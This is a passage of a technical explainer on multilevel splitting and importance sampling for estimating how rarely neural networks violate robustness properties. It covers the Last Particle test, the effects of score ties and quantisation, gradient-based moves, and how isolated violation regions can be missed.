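With two particles, a network needs a p of about 10⁻¹⁵ to pass 95% of the time. For a user who expects good networks to have a p far below p_c, this requirement is a small drawback, and using two particles cuts the number of steps by nearly 90%.

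Tit and colleagues report that their method's complexity is four orders of magnitude lower than that of Webb and colleagues' method. Their method uses 2 particles and about 50 moves per refresh, compared with about 1,000 particles and 1,000 moves for Webb and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from returning a decision instead of an estimate of the probability, and the rest comes from assuming that far fewer moves are enough to separate copied particles.

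### Complete but not sound

Tit and colleagues call their test complete but not sound, using two terms from formal verification. This means that the test always certifies a network that satisfies the property everywhere in the region, but can also certify one that violates it somewhere.

The test is complete because no particle can reach a score of zero when no input violates the property, so the run always uses up its m steps and ends with a certificate. This holds even if the Markov moves work badly. The test is unsound for two reasons. It is meant to certify networks with p below p_c, and many of those violate the property somewhere. It can also certify a network with p above p_c by chance, with probability at most α. If a fraction g of the networks in a population have a violation probability between 0 and p_c, and the rest have p ≥ p_c, the overall chance of an unsound certificate is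 at most α + (1 − α)g. Lowering p_c reduces g, and each tenfold reduction in p_c adds only a few steps.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with DeepPoly, a verification method that bounds the values each unit of a network can take over the whole region. DeepPoly is sound but incomplete, because its bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a property that holds. They used four MNIST networks, 100 images and uniform noise of up to ε per pixel, with N = 2, p_c = 10⁻³⁵ and 40 moves per step.

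| ε | Certified by DeepPoly | Certified by Last Particle | DeepPoly, seconds | Last Particle, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The two percentages measure different things. A DeepPoly certificate proves that no image within ε changes the label, even one an attacker chose, whereas a Last Particle certificate is only a claim that random noise changes the label with probability below 10⁻³⁵. As in the earlier comparison with certificates from robust training, the true share of robust images lies between the two percentages.

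By the earlier calculation for boxes, a network could pass this test even if it failed everywhere in a box that spans 90% of each pixel's permitted range.

In the second experiment, Tit and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, for which they could not run the verifier. They set N = 2, p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 moves per step, and used 100 photographs that each network classified correctly.

| Network | ε | Certified | Average network runs | Seconds per image |
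|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 71% | 1,388 | 20.8 |
| MobileNet | 0.03 | 64% | 1,274 | 18.7 |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 50% | 1,037 | 14.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 81% | 1,537 | 33.9 |
| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 71% | 1,434 | 31.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 59% | 1,160 | 25.5 |

The average number of runs falls as ε grows because the particles reach violations before the step limit on more images. A refusal to certify one of these images is reliable because it comes with violating inputs that anyone can check. The certificates have no such independent check, since confirming one at 95% confidence by plain sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ draws per image without a violation.

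### How good the resampling has to be

The Markov moves in these experiments avoid one of the problems that random walks have in high dimension. For standard normal inputs, the proposal is

x′ = (x + b w) / √(1 + b²)

where w is a fresh standard normal vector and b sets the size of the move. If x is standard normal, so is x′, and the pair has the same distribution in either order. The proposal thus preserves π₀ by itself, and the only reason to reject it is a score at or below the current level. For uniform noise, the method moves normal variables in this way and converts each to a uniform one before running the network. No proposal can then land outside the permitted pixel range, which is what made the simple random walk on 784 pixels almost useless.

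With two particles, the first step discards one and copies the other, so both then descend from a single draw from π₀. The whole run is effectively one long walk of a few thousand small moves. The Poisson law holds only if 40 of those moves are enough to make a copy practically independent of its original.

In their Proposition 4, Tit and colleagues prove that the depth of the m-th level converges exponentially fast to the gamma distribution as the number of moves per step, t, grows. The condition is that a proposal from any starting point has at least a fixed probability c of being a completely fresh draw from π₀. The proof runs the real algorithm alongside an ideal one. Whenever both draw the same fresh input and it scores above the level, the two coincide from then on. At level L, this happens within t moves with probability at least

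1 − ( 1 − c P( s(X) > L ) )^t

When the population is at a level that only one input in 10¹⁰ exceeds, t must be several times 10¹⁰/c before the formula guarantees anything useful. That is more work per step than plain sampling takes for the whole problem, because the proof counts only lucky jumps and ignores the progress a walk makes through small moves. Tit and colleagues say the rate is too pessimistic for practical purposes, and the true rate is difficult to estimate and depends heavily on the geometry of the score. The proposition therefore shows that some number of moves is always enough, but not that 40 are enough for any particular network.

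Too few moves can also make the test more likely to certify a network wrongly. With no moves, the level can never rise above the best initial score, so the run uses all m steps and certifies almost any network whose violations are rare. Using some moves, but too few, can have a milder effect of the same kind, because copies that stay near their originals explore less and the levels may rise more slowly than the Poisson law predicts.

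Two experiments compared the theory with cases where p is known exactly. Guyader and colleagues used a watermark detector with 20 normally distributed inputs that raises an alarm when the input vector points nearly along a secret direction. The true false-alarm probability was 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With 20 moves per step and 100 runs for each N, the relative error matched the formula even at N = 10. *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation* (Cérou, del Moral and colleagues, 2012) describes an adaptive algorithm that refreshes many particles at a time and whose idealized version has optimal variance in the limit. When Guyader and colleagues ran that algorithm on the same problem, its error matched its own theoretical formula only from about N = 500. They attribute their method's close agreement to the problem being extremely regular, and accept that the method surely does less well on some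 others.

Tit and colleagues checked the false-certificate rate using normal inputs and a linear score. They set p equal to p_c, the hardest case, with α = 5%, and ran the test 1,000 times for each combination of particle count (2, 20 or 100) and number of moves (25 to 200). The test wrongly certified between 2.6% and 5.2% of the time. With 1,000 runs and a true rate of 5%, chance alone shifts the measured rate by about 0.7 points, so the results don't contradict the theory. Even 25 moves were enough, and using more made no clear difference.

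In both experiments, the inputs that score above any given level form a simple shape (a double cone for the watermark, and everything beyond a flat boundary for the linear score), and a small move in the right direction always raises the score. The results show that the formulas and the code are right when the moves work well, but not how well the moves work on a trained network.

### Unbiased and repeatable estimates can still be wrong

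Multilevel splitting is unbiased even without perfect resampling, provided that the user fixes the levels and the size of the moves before the run and the Markov moves preserve the right distribution. This holds however slowly the moves explore.

To see this, let F_j be the fraction of particles that reach level L_j at stage j. For any function f of the input, define

A_j(f) = F₁ × … × F_j × (average of f over the particles after the j-th refresh)

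The claim is that A_j(f) has mean E[ f(X) 1{ s(X) ≥ L_j } ]. It holds before the first stage, when the particles are plain draws from π₀ and there is no level yet. Now suppose that it holds for stage j − 1, and write Qf(x) for the expected value of f after a particle moves from x. Each refreshed particle starts from a random survivor, so the expected average of f after the refresh is the average of Qf over the survivors. Multiplying this by F_j gives the average of 1{ s(x) ≥ L_j } Qf(x) over the whole population before the selection. By the claim for stage j − 1, A_j(f) therefore has mean

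E[ 1{ s(X) ≥ L_j } Qf(X) ] = E[ 1{ s(X) ≥ L_j } f(X) ]

where the equality holds because the moves preserve π₀ above L_j. Setting f = 1 at the last level gives p. The argument never requires the copies to separate.

The argument for unbiasedness fails when the algorithm picks levels from the current scores, because the same particles then determine both the level and the fraction above it. Guyader and colleagues quote a bias proportional to 1/N for the adaptive method of Cérou and colleagues, which is small compared with the standard deviation, proportional to 1/√N. To get an exactly unbiased estimate, a user can choose the levels and move sizes in a trial run, then keep them fixed in a new run.

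Unbiasedness alone is little help to someone who needs an upper limit on p. Doing nothing is a valid Markov move, since it preserves every distribution. Splitting with fixed levels and no movement is therefore unbiased, but its estimate is zero unless one of the original N draws violates the property. With N = 10⁴ and p = 10⁻⁹, at least 99,999 runs in 100,000 return zero, and the average is correct only because the very rare remaining runs hugely overestimate p. A hundred repeats would almost certainly all return zero, so they would show no variance even though the estimate is wrong.

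An unbiased estimate p̂ gives a lower limit on p. Because p̂ is never negative and its mean is p, the probability that it is 20p or more is at most 1/20; otherwise its mean would be higher than p. So p > p̂/20 with at least 95% confidence, however poor the moves are. There is no similar upper limit, because an unbiased estimate can be far too low nearly all the time.

The same thing can happen with moves that seem to work. Suppose every run finds one group of violations with total probability 10⁻¹², but only one run in a thousand finds another group with total probability 10⁻⁸. For the estimates to average to p, that one run must return about 10⁻⁵. Ten runs with N = 100 would then have a 99% chance of all missing the second group and giving estimates near 10⁻¹², mostly within a factor of three, when the true p is ten thousand times higher. The interval formula would give a reasonable-looking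 but wrong interval, because it assumes perfect resampling.

Splitting estimates can be unbiased and still mislead when there are too few runs, as has happened in simulations of molecules. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) studied systems that evolve randomly over time, where a copied path can follow the original up to the current level and then continue with new random numbers. They proved that splitting is unbiased for these systems with any score function and any number of particles, even when the levels are adaptive. The theorem could apply to a controller that meets random disturbances at each moment, but it doesn't cover a classifier that receives a single fixed input. In their simulations, confidence intervals from different score functions sometimes failed to overlap until the number of runs was large,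 even though every estimate was unbiased. They connect this with apparent bias, a known phenomenon in which typical runs miss the rare paths that contribute much of the probability. They recommend comparing results across several score functions, because repeated runs with a single one may all miss the same paths.

Adding particles may reduce the error only slowly. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that even with only two variables, the error can shrink much more slowly than the central limit theorem would imply.

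Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is correct. Tit and colleagues report that ten runs on the same MNIST image always gave the same decision. Their ten runs on the ACAS Xu networks also always agreed, including on nine cases that the test certified but a complete verifier did not.

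## What these methods need from the score function

People who recommend a "smooth" score for splitting usually mean that it should meet several requirements. Ties must be rare, because the algorithm ranks particles by score. The score must also rise along paths that lead to violations, because particles travel only by small moves. Methods that follow gradients also need a gradient that is neither zero nor misleading. A score can meet one of these requirements and fail another, and the remedies differ.

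### A pass-or-fail score

The least informative score is 1 for inputs that violate the property and −1 for all others. If AMLS uses this score with N = 10⁴ and ρ = 0.1 on a network with p = 10⁻⁹, almost certainly every particle scores −1, so the level is −1. All the particles reach that level, so the algorithm multiplies the estimate by 1, discards nothing, moves the particles around the whole region and repeats the step. The estimate never falls, so the stopping threshold P_min can't end the run.

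Requiring particles to score strictly above the tied value lets the algorithm proceed, but reduces it to plain sampling with N inputs. The product then has a single factor, p itself, which the algorithm estimates as the fraction of the N initial draws that violate the property.

The Last Particle test has a worse failure, which is that it can wrongly certify a network. Suppose it runs with two particles, p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, the step limit of 56 and 40 moves per step, on a network whose true p is 10⁻⁴. The test rejects any move to a score of −1 or below, so both particles stay put until a proposal lands on a violation. Each proposal, taken alone, follows π₀. A run makes two initial draws and at most 2,240 proposals, so the chance that any of them violates is at most 2,242 × 10⁻⁴, about 22%. The test therefore certifies the network in at least 77% of runs, even though its violation probability is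 a million times p_c.

### A score without ties can still be useless

With perfect resampling, the Poisson law gives the estimate a relative variance of p^(−1/N) − 1 for any score with a continuous distribution. This formula depends only on p and N, so even a nonsensical score would give the same variance. For example, a score could correctly identify which inputs violate but give every other input a random-looking negative number computed from the digits of its pixel values. The formula would still hold because ties would be extremely rare.

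Real Markov moves would make almost no progress with this score. At a level that one input in a million exceeds, the inputs above the level are scattered throughout the region, and a proposal of any ordinary size lands on one about once in a million tries, so the total work is the same as for plain sampling. The logit margin does better because a small change to the input usually changes the margin only a little. An input above the level then has many neighbours that are also above it, and a chain of small moves can cross from one part of the set above the level to another. How well this works depends on the shape of that set at each level. A later section covers scores whose slope leads away from violations.

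### What ties do to the estimate

Partial ties are more common than a pass-or-fail score, and they can distort an estimate without stopping the run. Suppose that 95% of inputs share the lowest score and the rest all have distinct scores, so the probability of scoring above the tie is 0.05. Even with perfect resampling, the Last Particle algorithm's estimate of this probability depends on a seemingly harmless detail of the code.

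If replacements must score strictly above the level, each of the 0.95N tied particles is replaced once. This multiplies the estimate by (1 − 1/N)^(0.95N), or about 0.39, which is nearly eight times too high. If replacements may also score exactly at the level, 95% of them tie again. The algorithm then makes about 19 replacements per particle before the whole population scores above the level, and the factor is about e^(−19) = 6 × 10⁻⁹. This is about nine million times too low and makes the network look far safer than it is.

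Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, derived a correction for each version. Let r be the number of times a score value appears in the run's list of levels. The factor for that value should be

1 − r/N  (replacements strictly above the level)

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + r)  (replacements at or above it)

Without ties, r = 1 and both formulas give the usual 1 − 1/N. In the example, r is about 0.95N in the first version and 19N in the second, and both formulas give 0.05. Both corrected estimates are unbiased, and the user doesn't need to know beforehand whether the scores tie.

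Walter's third remedy is a random tie-breaker. The algorithm attaches an independent uniform random number to each input it draws and ranks inputs with equal scores by that number. This restores the Poisson law, so the confidence intervals and the test from the previous section are valid again.

A random tie-breaker corrects the arithmetic but doesn't make violations easier to find. On a pass-or-fail score, it would reduce the expected number of steps to N log(1/p), but the steps would take more draws as the run goes on. Each replacement needs a higher random number than the last, so the algorithm rejects more draws before it finds one. Each particle still takes about 1/p draws to reach a violation.

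AMLS is less prone to the bias because it multiplies by the actual fraction of particles at or above the level. But it deadlocks whenever more than a fraction 1 − ρ of the population shares the lowest score (more than 90% when ρ = 0.1).

### Logits and probabilities

Splitting uses scores only to compare them. Replacing s with h(s), where h is strictly increasing and h(0) = 0, preserves the ranking. With the same random numbers, the same particles survive, the algorithm accepts the same moves, and the estimate is identical.

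Tit and colleagues define their score with either predicted probabilities or logits. With two classes, if the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by m, the logit score is −m and the probability score (the wrong class's probability minus the correct class's) is −tanh(m/2). Each score is an increasing function of the other, so the choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic.

However, computers round the probability score. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, has no number between 1 − 2⁻²⁴ and 1, so the score rounds to exactly −1 once the wrong class's probability is below 2⁻²⁵. This happens at m = 25 ln 2 ≈ 17.3, and all inputs with a larger lead get the same score. Even between leads of 12 and 17.3, the probability score takes only about 200 values, while the logit margin can take millions.

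| Number format | Lead at which the probability score becomes −1 | Gap between neighbouring numbers near 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 37.4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 17.3 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 8.3 | 0.008 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 6.2 | 0.06 |

Suppose the logit score is normally distributed under π₀ with mean −24 and standard deviation 4. A violation is then a six-standard-deviation event, with p = 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰. AMLS on the logit margin goes through the same ten or so levels as before. On the single-precision probability score, only 4.8% of the initial particles score above −1, so the cutoff for the top tenth is −1 and the run deadlocks at the first level. If a service reports probabilities to four decimal places, the same problem occurs at a lead of about 9.9.

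With three or more classes, the two scores can also rank inputs differently. For example, one input might have logits of 4, 3 and 0, and another 4, 2.8 and 2.8, with the first class correct for both. The first input is closer to violation by logit margin (−1.0 against −1.2), but the second is closer by probability (−0.44 against −0.46) because its third class takes up some of the probability. Both scores reach zero at the same inputs, so p is unaffected, but the particles may move differently. The difference between log-probabilities equals the logit margin exactly, so it can safely replace the margin if the software computes it without first rounding the probabilities.

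### Flat regions and quantised networks

Logits can also tie. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the input space, and on most pieces its margin has some slope, so ties there have probability zero. But if every unit of some layer outputs zero throughout a piece, and no connection bypasses that layer, the later layers receive the same values for every input in the piece and the score is constant. Controllers that clip their output also produce ties, but these are easier to fix. If a steering command is clipped to between −1 and 1 and the property limits it to at most 0.9, all inputs whose unclipped command is below −1 tie at −1. Scoring the command before clipping removes these ties without changing which inputs violate the property.

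A plateau in the score far below zero is harmless if it holds less than 90% of the inputs, because the first level will be above it. A plateau just below zero is more dangerous, because the whole population may get stuck on it.

Quantised networks, which store and compute numbers in a few bits to save memory and time, have plateaus everywhere. If we round the normal score from the previous example down to a whole number, 22% of the inputs that score at least −1 violate the property at the last stage, and AMLS passes. If we round down to a multiple of 2 instead, only 8.4% of the inputs that score at least −6 reach −4, so the run deadlocks at −6, three steps short of a violation.

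Breaking ties with a full-precision copy of the network works better than breaking them with a random number. Inputs are ranked first by the quantised margin and, when those are equal, by the full-precision margin. Violations are still defined by the quantised network, so p stays the same. Neighbouring inputs now have similar ranks, so the ranking can guide the particles even where the quantised margin is flat. Each proposal requires a second network run.

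### Properties built from "and" and "or"

If a property requires both A and B, failing either one violates it, so the score is max(s_A, s_B). If it requires only A or B, an input must fail both to violate it, so the score is min(s_A, s_B). In the standard image classification example, the output for the correct label must exceed the output for every wrong class, so the score is a maximum of margins. Property 2 of ACAS Xu, another standard example, is violated only when the output for "clear of conflict" exceeds all four others, so its score is a minimum of four differences.

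Engineers call these series and parallel systems. According to *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023), methods that learn where failures lie are less efficient on systems than on single components, partly because several failure modes contribute unevenly.

Neither operation creates ties if the parts have none. The trap is scale, because the order of a combined score depends on the units of its parts. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs, and let the property fail if x₁ ≥ 5.5 or x₂ ≥ 6. The first condition accounts for 95% of the violation probability, which is 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose a programmer records the first part in centimetres and the second in metres:

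s(x) = max( 100 (x₁ − 5.5), x₂ − 6 )

The first level is −4.7. One input in ten reaches it with x₂ ≥ 1.28, and about one in forty million reaches it with x₁ ≥ 5.45. The particles therefore move toward larger x₂. With 1,000 particles and 100 moves per refresh, the run makes about 900,000 proposals, which together have roughly a 2% chance of hitting the group with large x₁, so nearly every run returns about 10⁻⁹, twenty times too low. Without the factor of 100, both groups are in the population from the start. Dividing each part of the score by its standard deviation under π₀ is a precaution that takes little computation.

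Differences in units matter less when the score is the minimum of its parts. The simulation raises whichever part is lower, then the other, and can still reach inputs where both conditions for a violation hold. But minimums often come from conditional rules, whose parts are easy to code as pass or fail. For example, if a car must brake when an obstacle is within 10 metres, a violation requires both an obstacle that close and too little braking. If the programmer codes the distance condition as −1 or 1, all situations with more distant obstacles and too little braking may get the same score. Using 10 minus the distance in metres instead lets the particles approach the condition gradually.

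### Discontinuous scores in engineering

Sometimes no continuous score is available. In power grids and water networks, for example, when components are either working or broken, the flow that the network can deliver jumps from one value to another. *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) explains that, in the standard method, the score at which the top tenth begins may then fall in the middle of a large block of ties, which makes the next level ambiguous. In the extreme case, the whole population has the same score and the run gets stuck.

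Their algorithm adjusts the population size and the fraction at each level so that enough samples fall beyond the next level to continue. Suppose the user wants 100 samples there, and only 40 of the first 1,000 lie above the tie. Drawing about 1,500 more would supply the rest, and the factor for that level would be about 0.04 instead of 0.1. The method in effect uses plain sampling to cross each jump. This is practical when one sample in 25 clears the jump, but if only one in 10⁵ did, getting 100 samples past it would take about 10⁷ draws.

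Other methods do not need score values. *Reliability Analysis of Performance Functions via Adaptive Sequential Sampling* (Vořechovský, 2025) builds on the author's earlier method, which needs only the class of each outcome, such as safe, failed or no response. The earlier method gives each untested point the class of its nearest tested neighbour, then picks the next test point where the result would settle the classification of the most probability mass. It was very robust with few input variables, but the number of exploratory points it needed rose dramatically with dimension. The newer version assumes a smooth score and fits a Gaussian process to its numerical values, which reduces the number of tests and extends the method to more input variables. Neither version was designed for inputs with thousands of pixels.

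### Moving in Gaussian variables

A good score still needs moves that can follow it. The move of the previous section, x′ = (x + b w)/√(1 + b²), preserves only the standard normal distribution. For other inputs, Tit and colleagues move a standard normal vector u and convert it to an input x = T(u). Around an image x₀ with n pixel values, the conversions are:

- Normal noise with standard deviation σ: x = x₀ + σu.
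- Uniform noise of up to ε per pixel: x = x₀ + ε(2Φ(u) − 1), applied to each pixel, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. (The paper prints its inverse, Φ⁻¹, which isn't defined for most values of u.)
- Uniform noise within a Euclidean distance ε: draw n + 2 normal numbers instead of n, divide the vector by its length, drop the last two entries, and set x to x₀ plus ε times the rest.

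The last recipe uses the fact that dropping two coordinates of a uniformly random point on a sphere leaves a uniformly random point inside the ball in two fewer dimensions.

The score becomes s(T(u)). Since T(u) has distribution π₀, p doesn't change. If the inputs depend on one another, T can be the Rosenblatt transformation, which Chan and colleagues use. It converts the first normal number into the first input, the second into the second input given the first, and so on. It also works for discrete inputs, but a whole interval of u then maps to the same value, so the score has plateaus again.

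*MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) also proposed a sampler for standard normal space. The version in Chan and colleagues multiplies each coordinate by ρ and adds normal noise of variance 1 − ρ², which is the same as the move above when ρ = 1/√(1 + b²). Here ρ is a correlation, not the fraction of particles that AMLS keeps.

Moves with a small step size b usually succeed but barely separate a copy from its original, while larger steps fail more often. In the one-input example, a particle above the final level of 6 sits at 6.16 on average. From there, a move with b = 0.1 stays above 6 about 90% of the time, compared with about 14% for b = 0.5 and about 1% for b = 1. Adding thousands of inputs that don't affect the score leaves these figures unchanged. To balance the two effects, Tit and colleagues adjust b during the run to keep the rejection rate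 roughly constant.

Some input distributions, such as some that engineers infer from measurements, have no convenient conversion to a Gaussian. Thaler, Dhulipala and colleagues (2024) use Hamiltonian moves for such cases in *Reliability Analysis of Complex Systems using Subset Simulations with Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. Each particle gets a random momentum and follows a path computed from the gradient of log π₀, and the algorithm accepts or rejects the end point. Most of the computation goes into the gradients, so they train a separate network to predict them, which made the paths more than 20 times faster to compute. The network's predictions are least reliable for improbable inputs, which are the ones a rare-event run samples in its later stages. Gradient-based samplers may also be necessary when no Gaussian conversion is feasible, according to *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme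 for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025).

### Following the gradient of the score

Thaler and colleagues use gradients that describe the input distribution. With a neural network, it is also possible to compute the gradient of the score itself by back-propagation, the calculation used to train the network. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), by the three researchers who developed the Last Particle test, criticises earlier work for treating classifiers as black boxes when these gradients are readily available. It introduces an estimator of failure probabilities that uses them, and describes the estimator as highly efficient.

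Gradients should help a sampler find higher scores. If the score is linear in d normal inputs, a random move that changes each input by about b has length about b√d, but it typically changes the score only as much as a step of length b along the gradient. A step of length b√d along the gradient would raise the score √d times as much, which is 28 times for an MNIST image, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. A sampler can't get the full advantage, though, because particles that only climbed would bunch together, like the results of an adversarial attack, and would no longer be a fair sample of the inputs above a level.

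Gradient-based rare-event methods therefore build the climb into the distribution they sample. The condition s(x) ≥ 0 is no use for this, since it is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) replaces it with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and sharpens the step in stages. With violations at s ≥ 0, the weight and the target distribution are

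ℓ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(s(x) − L)))

π_κ(x) ∝ π₀(x) ℓ(x)

As κ grows and L approaches zero, the target distribution concentrates on the violating inputs. In the one-input example with L = 0, the weight well below the boundary is close to e^(κ(x − 6)). Multiplying the standard normal density by this weight shifts its mean to κ. A population at κ = 3 is therefore centred near x = 3, and raising κ moves it towards 6.

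Such a sequence of distributions can also give an estimate of p. The first distribution gives every input a weight of 1, and the last uses the exact condition 1{s(x) ≥ 0} as the weight. At each stage, the method averages the ratio of the new weight to the old one over the current particles. The product of these averages estimates p, just as the product of surviving fractions does in splitting.

For the moves, one option is Langevin dynamics, which *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (2026) applies to a smoothed target. In its basic form, a proposal takes a step uphill and adds noise:

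u′ = u + (η²/2) ∇ log π_κ(u) + η w

where η is the step size and w is standard normal. In Gaussian variables the gradient is

∇ log π_κ(u) = −u + κ (1 − ℓ(u)) ∇s(u)

The first term pulls the particle towards typical inputs, and the second pushes it towards violation but fades once the particle is well past L. A Metropolis–Hastings step then accepts or rejects the proposal, which keeps the distribution correct.

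Methods that use the gradient of the score s depend on its scale, whereas splitting does not. Multiplying s by ten makes the gradient's push on each move ten times larger. Back-propagation usually takes about twice as long as running the network, so a move with a fresh gradient takes about as long as three moves without one. Using the gradient therefore saves time only if it cuts the number of moves to less than about a third.

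Where the gradient vanishes, as it does on a flat piece of a ReLU network or almost anywhere in a quantised one, the second term is zero and the particle moves at random, using three times the computation. Probability scores are nearly as bad, because with two classes and a logit margin of 24, the slope of the score with respect to the margin is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The conversion to uniform noise also weakens gradients, by a factor of 90 for a pixel at u = 3, which is close to its limit.

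A large gradient can also point in a misleading direction. When the score takes a maximum over the wrong classes, its gradient depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class at that input, even if most violations involve another class. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026), which looks for the few input directions that matter to a rare event, finds that the relevant place to sample gradients is near the failure boundary. Typical inputs are far from this boundary.

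Kinks also cause problems for Hamiltonian moves, which approximate a curved path by many short steps. In *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*, Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024) proved that with ReLU units the error of one step of size ε can be of order ε, instead of the usual ε³. For a step of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is an error of 0.01 instead of 0.000001. Their theorem is about sampling a network's weights, but the margin has the same sort of kinks as a function of the inputs, so sampling inputs is also likely to require shorter steps or produce more rejections.

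A bad gradient wastes computation, but the moves still preserve the target distribution as long as the accept-or-reject step uses the true score and the correct proposal densities. The gradients can therefore come from a full-precision copy of a quantised network, or from a smoothed version of a clipped controller, while the deployed system alone determines which inputs count as violations.

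## How isolated violations are missed

A violation is isolated if particles can't reach it by following rising scores from typical inputs. Splitting and importance sampling can both miss it and still return an estimate that looks precise.

### A basin that no particle enters

Suppose a network has five inputs, distributed uniformly over a box, and p = 10⁻⁹. All the violations lie in a small box that spans 1.6% of each input's range. The scores rise towards it only within a larger box, the basin, which spans 6.3% of each range and has probability 10⁻⁶. A ring of very low scores surrounds the basin and is wider than any single Markov move. The scores also climb gently to a maximum of −0.01 on a broad hill elsewhere in the region.

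AMLS begins with N = 10⁴ draws from π₀. The chance that none of them lands in the basin is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99.0%

In such a run, the highest-scoring particles are all on the hill. The first level is above the scores in the ring, so the algorithm rejects every move into the ring and no particle can cross it. The levels climb towards −0.01, the running estimate drops below P_min, and the run returns zero, as it would for a network with no violations.

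More moves don't help, because the proposals are small steps from particles on the hill. With M = 1000, the algorithm makes ten million proposals at each level. That many independent draws from π₀ would land in the basin about ten times.

Repeating the run doesn't help much either. Thirty runs all return zero with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%. With fixed levels and moves, the estimate is unbiased, so its average over all possible runs is 10⁻⁹. Since 99% of runs return zero, the remaining 1% must average 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times too high. These runs overestimate because a single particle in the basin makes up one ten-thousandth of the first population, while the basin has only a millionth of the probability.

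| Probability of the basin | Runs that miss it | Chance that 30 runs all miss it | Average estimate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 37% | almost zero | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 5% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 74% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% | 97% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The chance of a miss depends on the size of the basin, not on how much of it violates the property. Even if every input in the basin were a violation, so that p was 10⁻⁶, 99% of runs would still return zero.

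The Last Particle test does worse because it starts with so few particles. With two particles, p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and 56 steps, a network with p = 10⁻⁹ has a 1.8% chance of being certified under the Poisson law. But the test would certify this network in more than 99.99% of runs, because the chance that either initial particle lies in the basin is two in a million.

Rare, very large estimates also occur in practice. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a randomly moving particle that could pass between two stable states by either of two routes. With one choice of score, six million splitting runs gave an average estimate of 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The hundred largest estimates averaged 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ and made up about three-quarters of the total, while the rest averaged only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A random thousand of these runs would have about a 2% chance of including any of those hundred.

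### The same error in importance sampling

In the earlier importance-sampling example, x is standard normal, violations start at x = 6, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred at 6. Now suppose that inputs below −5 also violate the property. They are much more common than those above 6, and the violation probability becomes

p = P(Z ≥ 6) + P(Z ≤ −5) = 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.88 × 10⁻⁷

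A draw from the proposal falls below −5 with probability 2 × 10⁻²⁸, so in practice none does. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ with an apparent relative error of 2.6%, but the true value is about 290 times higher.

This estimator is unbiased too. Any draw below −5 would have a weight of at least e⁴⁸, or 7 × 10²⁰, and with enough draws these weights would bring the average up to p, but the number required is impractical. With the second region included, the variance formula gives 4 × 10³⁰ draws for a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs only 3.5 × 10⁸, so it is far better than using this proposal, but the 10,000 draws give no sign of the problem.

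A search can easily end up at 6 even though the violations near −5 are more probable. This happens with the score max(x − 6, 10(−5 − x)), whose two parts differ in scale, as in the earlier example with centimetres and metres. The cross-entropy method and a gradient attack that starts from zero both end up at 6, and so does splitting in about 97% of runs with 10⁴ particles.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. In their setting, violations occur at x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But if the number of draws grows only polynomially, the estimate settles near P(X ≥ γ) and the relative error computed from the draws stays moderate. The example above has γ = 6 and k = 5/6. When k is above 1, the missed region is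 so much rarer than the other that leaving it out hardly changes the estimate, so missing it is dangerous only when k is at or below 1.

According to the paper, splitting can similarly underestimate p without the error being detected. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) describe the same weakness in importance-sampling methods that adapt a single proposal.

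### Breitung's counterexamples

Subset simulation can miss a region even without a ring of low scores or a tiny basin. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) built several examples with only two inputs in which the method goes wrong. In the journal version, Breitung (2019) warns that it depends on unstated premises about the shape of the failure region.

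In one example, u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal inputs, and the property fails if u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5. The first condition accounts for 99% of the violation probability. With the sign changed so that violations have s ≥ 0, the score is the larger of two parts:

s₁ = 0.1u₁ − 0.85 up to u₁ = 3.5, and u₁ − 4 beyond it

s₂ = u₂ − 2.3 up to u₂ = 2, and 0.1u₂ − 0.5 beyond it

The first part rises slowly and then quickly, while the second does the opposite. The normal distribution gives the share of inputs that pass each level by each route:

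| Level | By way of u₁ | By way of u₂ |
|---|---|---|
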